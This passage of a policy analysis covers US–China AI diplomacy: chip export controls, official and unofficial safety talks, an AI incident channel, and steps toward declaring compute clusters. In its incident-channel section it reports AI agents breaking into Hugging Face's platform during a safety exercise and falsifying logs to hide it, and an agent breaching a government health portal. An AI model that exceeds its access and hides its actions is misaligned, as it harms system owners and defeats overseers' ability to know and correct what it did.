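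Anthropic argued the opposite in a policy paper that month. It said that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would be pressed to release products before checking that they were safe, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Tighter controls, it argued, would preserve the American lead and leave time for safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from tighter controls, but its argument doesn't depend on that. McGuire and Bessent also think the United States negotiates better when it is well ahead.

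Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that the paper didn't explain how deeper safety engagement could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue harder.

The November rule was a small test of that. Washington tightened the controls, and three days later Xi still met Trump and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. So at least once, talks continued despite a new restriction. But that agreement didn't require Beijing to disclose any information, as a declaration would. Triolo's objection is much stronger against a declaration, because the tighter the controls are, the more Beijing loses by listing its chips. The people who most want strict controls would also gain the most from a Chinese register, which gives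 Beijing a good reason to refuse one.

Mallaby wants a pact with China in return for chips, but China could keep the chips if it later left the pact.

### Beijing's complaint

Chinese officials attacked the November rule as a trade matter. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman also called it "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its own law to other countries' companies. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures but asked for a return to consultation. Neither ministry made AI safety talks conditional on chips.

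Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the state newspaper Global Times that the US rule was hasty and came from domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). If Beijing shares that view, it has reason to doubt that any concession on chips would last. A promise from the Treasury might not hold if another department gained more influence with the president.

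### Possible terms

An amnesty for chips already in China would remove the most direct reason to leave them off a list. Washington would promise not to act against the owner of any chip that China declared by a fixed date. The closest current policy is BIS's advice that companies that have broken its 2023 rule should report themselves, which usually leads to a lighter penalty but not immunity.

Middlemen face the most risk, however, and American prosecutors have already charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations. No administration could easily drop those cases, so an amnesty would probably cover only owners. That would leave China's suppliers exposed unless the register omitted serial numbers, which would make it harder for inspectors to check. An amnesty would also reward past smuggling, and buyers might count on a second one.

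Beijing would dislike the word "amnesty" because it implies an offence, and Beijing considers the controls illegitimate. Some Chinese companies might also need an amnesty from Beijing, because anyone who smuggled in an H200 this year probably evaded China's import licences. The treaty could avoid the problem by committing both governments not to ask how a declared chip arrived.

Beijing would find it hard to believe a broader promise not to use declared data for enforcement at all. If the United States blacklisted a distributor a month after receiving China's list, Beijing couldn't tell whether the lead came from the list or from a spy. The promise also wouldn't bind Congress unless Congress passed it into law. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures the administration had given it on licences for named Chinese companies. The Pentagon had added three of them, Alibaba,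 Baidu and BYD, to a list of firms linked to China's military after their licences were approved. A neutral custodian could withhold chip types from Washington, but then the United States would lose much of the information it wanted from the Chinese list.

Tying chip licences to declarations would let two governments that distrust each other trade concessions in stages. Alibaba asked for about 875,000 more chips than it got. Washington could release some of them each year that China updated its list of declared clusters, and stop if the updates stopped. A somewhat similar American scheme let approved data centres abroad import chips without a licence for every shipment, but the November rule abolished it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). There is also a precedent for consulting the buyers. Alibaba and ByteDance commented through Nvidia on the conditions Washington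 planned for H200 sales, according to a House committee summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Lawmakers treated this as a scandal, so Washington is unlikely to consult the buyers this way again soon.

H200s would make a poor reward, though, because Beijing is rejecting the ones it could already have. More advanced chips, memory or chipmaking tools would be worth more to China, but memory and tools would help Chinese factories make chips that no foreigner has counted.

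Licences for rented clusters may be the easiest thing to trade. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already rent more training capacity abroad than they would gain from all the chips Washington had licensed for China by May. BIS will review the data centres' applications case by case, and it could approve those whose Chinese tenants agreed to declare what they rent. Inspectors would not have to enter China. But Washington would have to let Chinese companies keep training on American chips, which the Treasury wrote the rule to prevent, and Beijing would have to cooperate with a rule it calls coercion.

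Trump may not be able to make such offers for long. The Business Times lists bills that would restrict remote access to chips, require location tracking in advanced processors and let Congress block chip licences for China. Tracking could give Washington its own record of where newly sold American chips are, and so make a Chinese declaration less revealing. It would also increase Beijing's fear of backdoors.

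### As China makes more of its own chips

Some of these problems should shrink as Huawei and others produce more chips. If China's capacity doubled and smuggling stopped, smuggled chips would fall from nearly a quarter of the total to about an eighth, and Washington would give up less by granting an amnesty. A list made up mostly of Huawei chips would also expose few smugglers.

A declaration of Chinese-made chips would be harder to check, because inspectors couldn't compare it with Nvidia's sales records. It would also reveal more about Chinese factories, and American licences would lose their value as a reward. Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that keeping Nvidia out speeds up China's shift to its own chips by giving Huawei a protected home market.

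Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Epoch AI's projection of Huawei's 2028 output supports him. American chips will probably still be worth bargaining for then, but H200s won't be, since they are already two generations behind Nvidia's newest line.

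## What have the official US–China talks on AI produced?

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since May 2024. The talks have produced a pledge about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and, according to one American official, an understanding about military decisions. None of these obliges either government to declare any clusters.

| Meeting | Commitment on AI | Who announced it |
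|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | None | – |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry and Scott Bessent |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | None, but Washington proposed an incident alert system | – |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
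| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent alone, on television |

### Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round during Biden's term.

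Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima that November. They affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Beijing included the nuclear pledge in its own summary of the meeting.

The pledge changed little for the United States, which had already adopted that policy in 2022. It was a bigger step for China, which doesn't seem to have promised this publicly before. But neither government could check whether the other was keeping the pledge, and they set up no way to do so. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail.

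### From a "protocol" to an incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" and spoke broadly of promoting AI's development and governance. Bessent described a narrower "protocol", meant particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Washington and Beijing could keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists without telling each other how many chips they own. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from Stanford University's DigiChina forum, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

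Bessent made a more specific proposal in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's talks at the White House. He suggested to He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He was talking about incidents, though an advocate of declaring clusters might say the same.

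US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed AI-related issues, and Beijing didn't say whether it accepted the US proposal for an alert system.

At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI, in three sentences and about 45 words. According to both, the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese text, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

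The US and Chinese accounts differ slightly on timing, with the White House promising the next exchange "by" November and China "in" November. They differ more over the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China called it the AI Dialogue, and its foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

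The change from Bessent's proposal to the agreed wording matters more than either of these. Bessent proposed a notification mechanism, under which each government would be expected to tell the other when something went wrong. The agreed wording provides only for a communication channel, which neither side is obliged to use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would pass on.

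Before the November round, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the arrangement shouldn't remain a verbal promise. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss in November?* proposed that the two sides first define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and how to deal with a side that didn't report. A duty to report incidents would be closer to a declaration than anything the governments have agreed. The account doesn't set policy, but people close to the Chinese negotiators told its writers that time had been too short in September to settle the details.

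### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides next to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also described the channel as a way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, which is closer to his original proposal than to the agreed text.

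Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated his phrase about human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The declaration that the two leaders signed with Putin the same day has four points, none of them about AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI. He gave two versions, both quoted by The Straits Times. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign. A human could also be "involved" by approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds, which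 is less than the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Xi may have agreed in private and Beijing preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have presented Xi's usual remark about human control as a firm military agreement. The second explanation is a little more likely because Beijing was willing to publish the nuclear pledge in 2024. The White House hasn't put this agreement in writing either.

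Even if Xi did agree, neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. Beijing would have to give something up to accept such limits, and Bessent didn't mention any limits.

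### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the body that handles their trade talks, but neither government appears to have announced that the round was held or published any result from it. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

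Washington may count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange the White House promised "by November", which is how The Korea Times interpreted the promise. If it does, the two sides met the deadline with an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

United Daily News calls the September talks between Bessent and He the first dialogue on AI, but that leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. The two men also run the trade negotiations, so the AI talks are led by senior officials who meet often, but are also tied to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could stop too, just as a dispute over Taiwan stopped the nuclear talks in 2024.

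The G20 summit in Miami is not due until 14–15 December, so it has produced nothing yet. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Trump Says Xi Jinping Will Visit the G20 Summit in Miami* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump Says Putin Declined the Invitation* (2026) reports him saying only that China would be represented in some form. New technology is one of the summit's main themes, so AI could come up even if the two presidents don't discuss it separately.

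### What the commitments leave out

None of the commitments either government has announced mentions computing capacity, AI clusters, data centres, verification or inspection, and none gives a role to an international body. The UN came up only in China's account of the Geneva talks, as a Chinese position.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would come closest to disclosure. It could show each side how the other looks for dangerous abilities in a model, but a laboratory can explain its tests without revealing how many chips trained the model. An incident report could also leave out the size of a cluster. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped control, Beijing would need to know what the agent was doing and how to stop it much more than the size of the cluster running it.

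In the three-way declaration from Shenzhen, published by Xinhua, the leaders promise to reform the UN, affirm the principle of state consent, and warn that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction". The warning is about courts, so it is weak evidence of how either president would view a registry of AI clusters. Still, neither seems eager to give new powers to officials he doesn't control.

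### What the channel could do

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and the case for it is strongest when one country can't tell an accident from an attack. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if agents breached sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack.

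A call could provide that assurance only if the calling government knew what had happened. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement for such incidents, only state laws such as California's.

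Even a company that reports incidents promptly may be slow to discover them. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could have gone a week without knowing that it had an attack to explain.

The experts also disagree about what should count as an incident. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would lead the governments to use the channel more often and get used to it, but they would also have to admit to many more embarrassing failures. If they reserved the channel for the serious harms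 Chan describes, their first real call might come during a crisis.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The channel seems better suited to accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. It could still help after an attack by criminals, when both governments might want to establish that neither was responsible. Sisson says that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, both leaders should be told quickly. A channel run by finance officials would then need a fast way to reach the presidents. China's list of results from Washington also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which might provide one.

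Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. After an accident, each side would be giving the other details of a weakness in its own systems.

McGuire, who favours narrow talks, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

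Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's aim was to keep talking and drag things out. The evidence from Shenzhen fits his view so far. Two months after meeting in Washington, the presidents had added an unwritten understanding about military decisions and Trump's vague promise of "joint guardrails". But two months is a short time, and the United States brought in new chip restrictions the same week, so Beijing had little reason to make concessions.

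Chan is more positive about the talks but also sees limits to what they can achieve. He thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for Trump to approve discussions, yet he calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, though she said a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. For the incident channel, a modest agreement would have to settle at least what counts as an incident and who would answer calls. Neither government appears to have announced a decision on these points.

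## What have scholars and former officials agreed in unofficial talks?

Scientists, scholars and retired officials from both countries have gone further in writing than their governments. In 2024 a group that included a former Chinese vice foreign minister signed a text in which they looked forward to states checking each other's declarations of large training runs. But none of the published texts proposes that states declare their clusters to an international body, and when the official dialogue resumed in 2026, Chinese scholars mostly proposed other things.

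### How the talks work

Track II talks are unofficial meetings of scholars, scientists and former officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also take part in a private capacity. A research institute or foundation usually pays for the talks. Participants may normally repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so they can try out ideas that a diplomat couldn't raise without committing a government. Eight such dialogues on AI took place between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024.

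Most of these meetings publish little or nothing. The main exception is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has issued a signed statement after each of its five meetings. According to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, its first conveners in 2023 included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists wrote their statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second.

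### Five statements

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023. IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain level of ability and called on governments to "monitor large-scale data centers". Each government would have monitored its own data centers, with no duty to share its findings.

The group moved closer to a computing threshold in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for domestic registration of "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds", but gave no figures. An international audit would judge whether each country's rules met a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. This is similar to Belfield's plan. The signatories included former vice minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu and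 the head of research at ByteDance.

The Venice meeting of September 2024 went furthest. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body to make sure states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and disclosure. The signatories also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into verification that protects secrets. They wrote that such methods, possibly including mechanisms built into AI chips, might one day let states verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs". Fu signed again, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zhipu's chief scientist and a researcher at Anthropic.

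A declaration of training runs is a use declaration, the more sensitive kind. The signatories presumably chose it because they worry about dangerous models, and the danger comes from what is run on the chips. But nobody can check such declarations without knowing where the large clusters are, so the Venice text would need something like a register, which it doesn't propose.

After Venice the statements became less specific about registration. The July 2025 statement, from Shanghai, was about AI systems that deceive their developers. Its signatories asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, but these lines concern what an AI system does. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth statement, from 2026, as a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks, with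 biological misuse close behind. The priorities it lists include protecting critical infrastructure and building the capacity to evaluate models. A government could do both without revealing how many chips it has.

The meetings' different themes may be enough to explain this. Official interest had also fallen by then, since Trump had revoked the American reporting order. The signatories probably knew about verification. Robert Trager, who co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance*, signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and Ed Felten, who helped design the sealed list for North Korea, signed the first statement.

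### Brookings, Tsinghua and Singapore

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. In 2020 they wrote publicly about limits on military AI, such as targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack. In 2024 the two institutions published a shared glossary of AI terms. Neither text covers national computing capacity. A glossary would still help anyone drafting a register, because the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a cluster.

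Singapore has hosted a broader effort, in which more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a 2025 list of research priorities, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The contributors named in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include staff of Huawei and Microsoft. The Singapore text uses "verification" to mean testing whether an AI system behaves as intended. Xue, the Tsinghua scholar, told Euronews (2025) that rival governments have reason to cooperate on this because they "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". Safety research is much easier to share than a list of data centres, because a government can help a rival avoid accidents without learning or revealing how strong either side is.

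In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The letter did not ask for the body to cover clusters.

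### What Chinese scholars proposed in 2026

Chinese experts published proposals when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, summarised several of them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and noted that the proposals don't reflect official policy.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made reciprocity her first principle. She said the two countries should exchange reports of safety incidents, methods for evaluating models, and techniques for finding a system's weaknesses by attacking it. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security matters, and against leaving global governance to a closed group of powerful countries. If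 a US–China council ran a register of commercial clusters, the arrangement would go against both warnings. A register with equal duties and a wider membership might satisfy her on reciprocity and openness, but she would probably still question including a cloud company's data centres.

Other scholars discussed only nuclear weapons or general principles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wanted to extend the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to work out in more detail how to assess the risks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework.

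Three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Xiao (2026) offered the fullest agenda, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. She puts misuse by non-state actors first, as the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation", and suggests that the two governments agree on types of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. For malfunctions of advanced systems, she proposes a joint technical working group on topics such as pre-release testing and incident reporting. For crisis communication, she would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies.

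None of these proposals mentions declaring clusters, and none of the scholars explains the omission. Xiao's order of priorities accounts for some of it. A criminal group can misuse AI with a stolen or freely available model and a modest number of chips, so a register of the largest clusters would do almost nothing to stop it. The register would matter more for what governments and big companies might build, the subject on which they trust each other least. In May, Xiao had already called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, and she thinks the main obstacles are political.

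Chinese scholars have written about verification. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is close to what Baker and colleagues need for use declarations, though Dong has independent testers in mind and doesn't discuss foreign governments. Fudan University's commentary on the May summit calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". Its test is whether chip sales go through, which is very different from counting the chips China already has.

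### Do governments listen?

Supporters of unofficial talks often cite the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting, so it has an interest in the comparison. The history partly supports Noema's claim. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, and by December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering President Kennedy three of them. The two governments then failed to agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty did not cover underground tests.

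For AI, the dates give a rough test of who influenced whom.

| Idea | Unofficial version | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | IDAIS, 31 October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 |
| Governments should monitor large data centres | IDAIS, 31 October 2023 | Biden's order, 30 October 2023 |
| Emergency plans for severe AI incidents | IDAIS, September 2024 | Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 |
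| A US–China channel for AI incidents | Xiao, May 2026 | Both governments, September 2026 |

The governments spoke first in the top two rows, so the scientists can't have been the source of the official wording there. Their influence is more plausible in the other two. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi's July speech called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". This is close to the language agreed in Venice, but Xi spoke nearly two years later, and Chinese leaders have other scientific advisers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* mentions one, Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. The incident channel closely matches Xiao's proposals, but Western researchers had suggested similar hotlines for years, and Bessent could have taken the idea from any of them.

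There is little evidence that unofficial talks led to the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, though people also credit them with it. The United States already had that policy, and one of its officials publicly urged China to match it in May 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations, but neither statement mentions who decides to launch nuclear weapons. Private discussions may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with the idea, but outsiders can't check that.

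The talks seem to have helped build institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of China's AI safety institute to a small group of Chinese scientists, and argues that senior Chinese figures "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a global statement on extinction risk. MIRI notes that three IDAIS signatories, Xue, Yao and Zeng Yi, now lead the institute. It could advise Beijing on declaring its largest AI clusters.

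### Three objections

The most serious objection is that the participants lack authority. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold most knowledge of advanced AI while governments make the decisions. No employee of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Google or Meta signed any of the four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025, although these companies own many of the largest American clusters. The talks also reach Chinese officials more easily than American ones. The scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, but the American administration's science adviser dismisses existential risk, so a statement on it is unlikely to impress the administration.

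Critics also say that Chinese delegates aren't free to dissent. Most work for state universities or laboratories and would be unwise to contradict the leadership abroad. They do disagree with each other within limits. Cai's warning against a closed club, for example, seems to conflict with the claim that only two countries can lead. Xiao wants experts to meet in third countries or online, where they can disagree without risking future travel, a concern that applies to Americans too. If Fu would sign only what Beijing could tolerate, her signature in Venice suggests that Beijing allowed discussion of mutual checks on training runs in 2024, though not that it wanted the checks.

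The remaining objection is that the signatories agreed with each other before they met. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for Shanghai, 21 of whom had signed at least one earlier statement. Their priorities also differ from those of governments. In consultations before a UN meeting in the summer of 2026, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Prominent scientists disagree too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and blames recent incidents mainly on poor engineering.

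The 11 newcomers in Shanghai are more relevant to a register of AI clusters because two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, which would have to supply much of the data for any Chinese declaration.

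## Which smaller steps could come before a declaration?

A government that won't declare its clusters now might still accept a smaller step that would make a declaration easier later. Arms control specialists call such steps confidence-building measures, because they reduce mistrust without limiting what either side may build. Nobody seems to have published a full sequence from the incident channel to an international registry of clusters. The table combines steps that various people have proposed into one, starting with those that would reveal least.

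| Step | What each side would reveal | Who would have to authorise it | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident channel | Some of its own accidents | Both presidents, who have agreed to it | Someone answers an unannounced call |
| 2. Shared units and definitions | Nothing about its clusters | Standards officials | Both sides add up the same list of chips and get the same total |
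| 3. Public reports by companies | Size of large commercial sites | The companies, or a regulator that orders them to publish | Figures roughly match satellite estimates |
| 4. Exchange of safety-testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities | Agencies that test models, with political approval | Each side repeats the other's test and gets the same result |
| 5. Joint verification trial | How well its measuring methods work | Science and security agencies, and any host country | Both teams find chips that the organisers hid |
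| 6. One reciprocal visit | One site in detail | The site's owner and the security services | The visitors' count matches the figure they received beforehand |
| 7. Confidential exchange of totals | National capacity | Both presidents, after consulting their armed forces | A second year's figures arrive on time and fit the first |
| 8. International registry | Every large site, to more governments | Both presidents, and probably both legislatures if inspectors come too | Inspectors can follow up a suspected missing site |

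The order of these steps suits Washington better than Beijing. China might be more willing to admit one team of visitors, or even list its ten largest sites, than to give yearly totals that reveal Huawei's output.

### An incident channel that someone answers

Trump and Xi have approved the channel, but it may not exist yet. Bessent didn't say in his November speech whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

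Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan island in 2001. A separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. If the AI channel also needed 48 hours' notice, a call requested when OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July would have gone through on 13 July, the day the attack ended. By contrast, Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to an article on the security policy website War on the Rocks.

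A signed text would be weak evidence that the channel works. A technically competent official answering an unannounced test call within an hour would be better evidence, and an answered call during a dispute over Taiwan would be better still.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings alongside any hotline. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Even the maritime talks stopped in 2022, when China cancelled a round over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

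Officials who have to describe an incident to each other soon need shared terms, and the same officials could start agreeing on terms for describing clusters.

### A common unit, then public figures

The two governments would have to agree how many H100-equivalents a Huawei Ascend 910C or an Nvidia H20 counts as, whether to measure speed on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and where one cluster ends and another begins. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit alone could determine whether a site like Horinger has to be declared.

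Experts could find most of the disagreements about how to count computing power without any real data. Someone would invent an inventory of, say, 20 buildings with mixed chips, and an American team and a Chinese team would each calculate the total. If their answers differed, they could trace the difference chip by chip. China's 2025 action plan already calls for unified standards for computing power, so Beijing could join this work without changing its policy.

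Companies could publish their figures without any agreement between governments. American companies would give up little by doing so, and Chinese companies would give up more because they disclose less today. Belfield suggests that the United States and the allies that make advanced chips bring together experts from companies and government to settle what data centres should report, and that these governments share "limited, aggregated information" with each other at an early stage.

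Companies could publish the power use of their sites, which analysts could roughly check against satellite estimates. If they did so for 20 sites, about four figures would normally fall outside Epoch AI's margin of error, while ten would suggest false reports or a faulty method. Confirmed figures from a few Chinese sites would also help analysts correct their estimates of the others. Once a figure is public, a government loses nothing by repeating it in a declaration.

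### Comparing safety tests

Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing practices next. The obvious American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements. China's AI safety institute is a network of existing institutions, some of which test models, so Beijing would have to choose a representative. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this mismatch as a possible obstacle. CAISI also can't decide which models companies release, and officials reportedly told it in June to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

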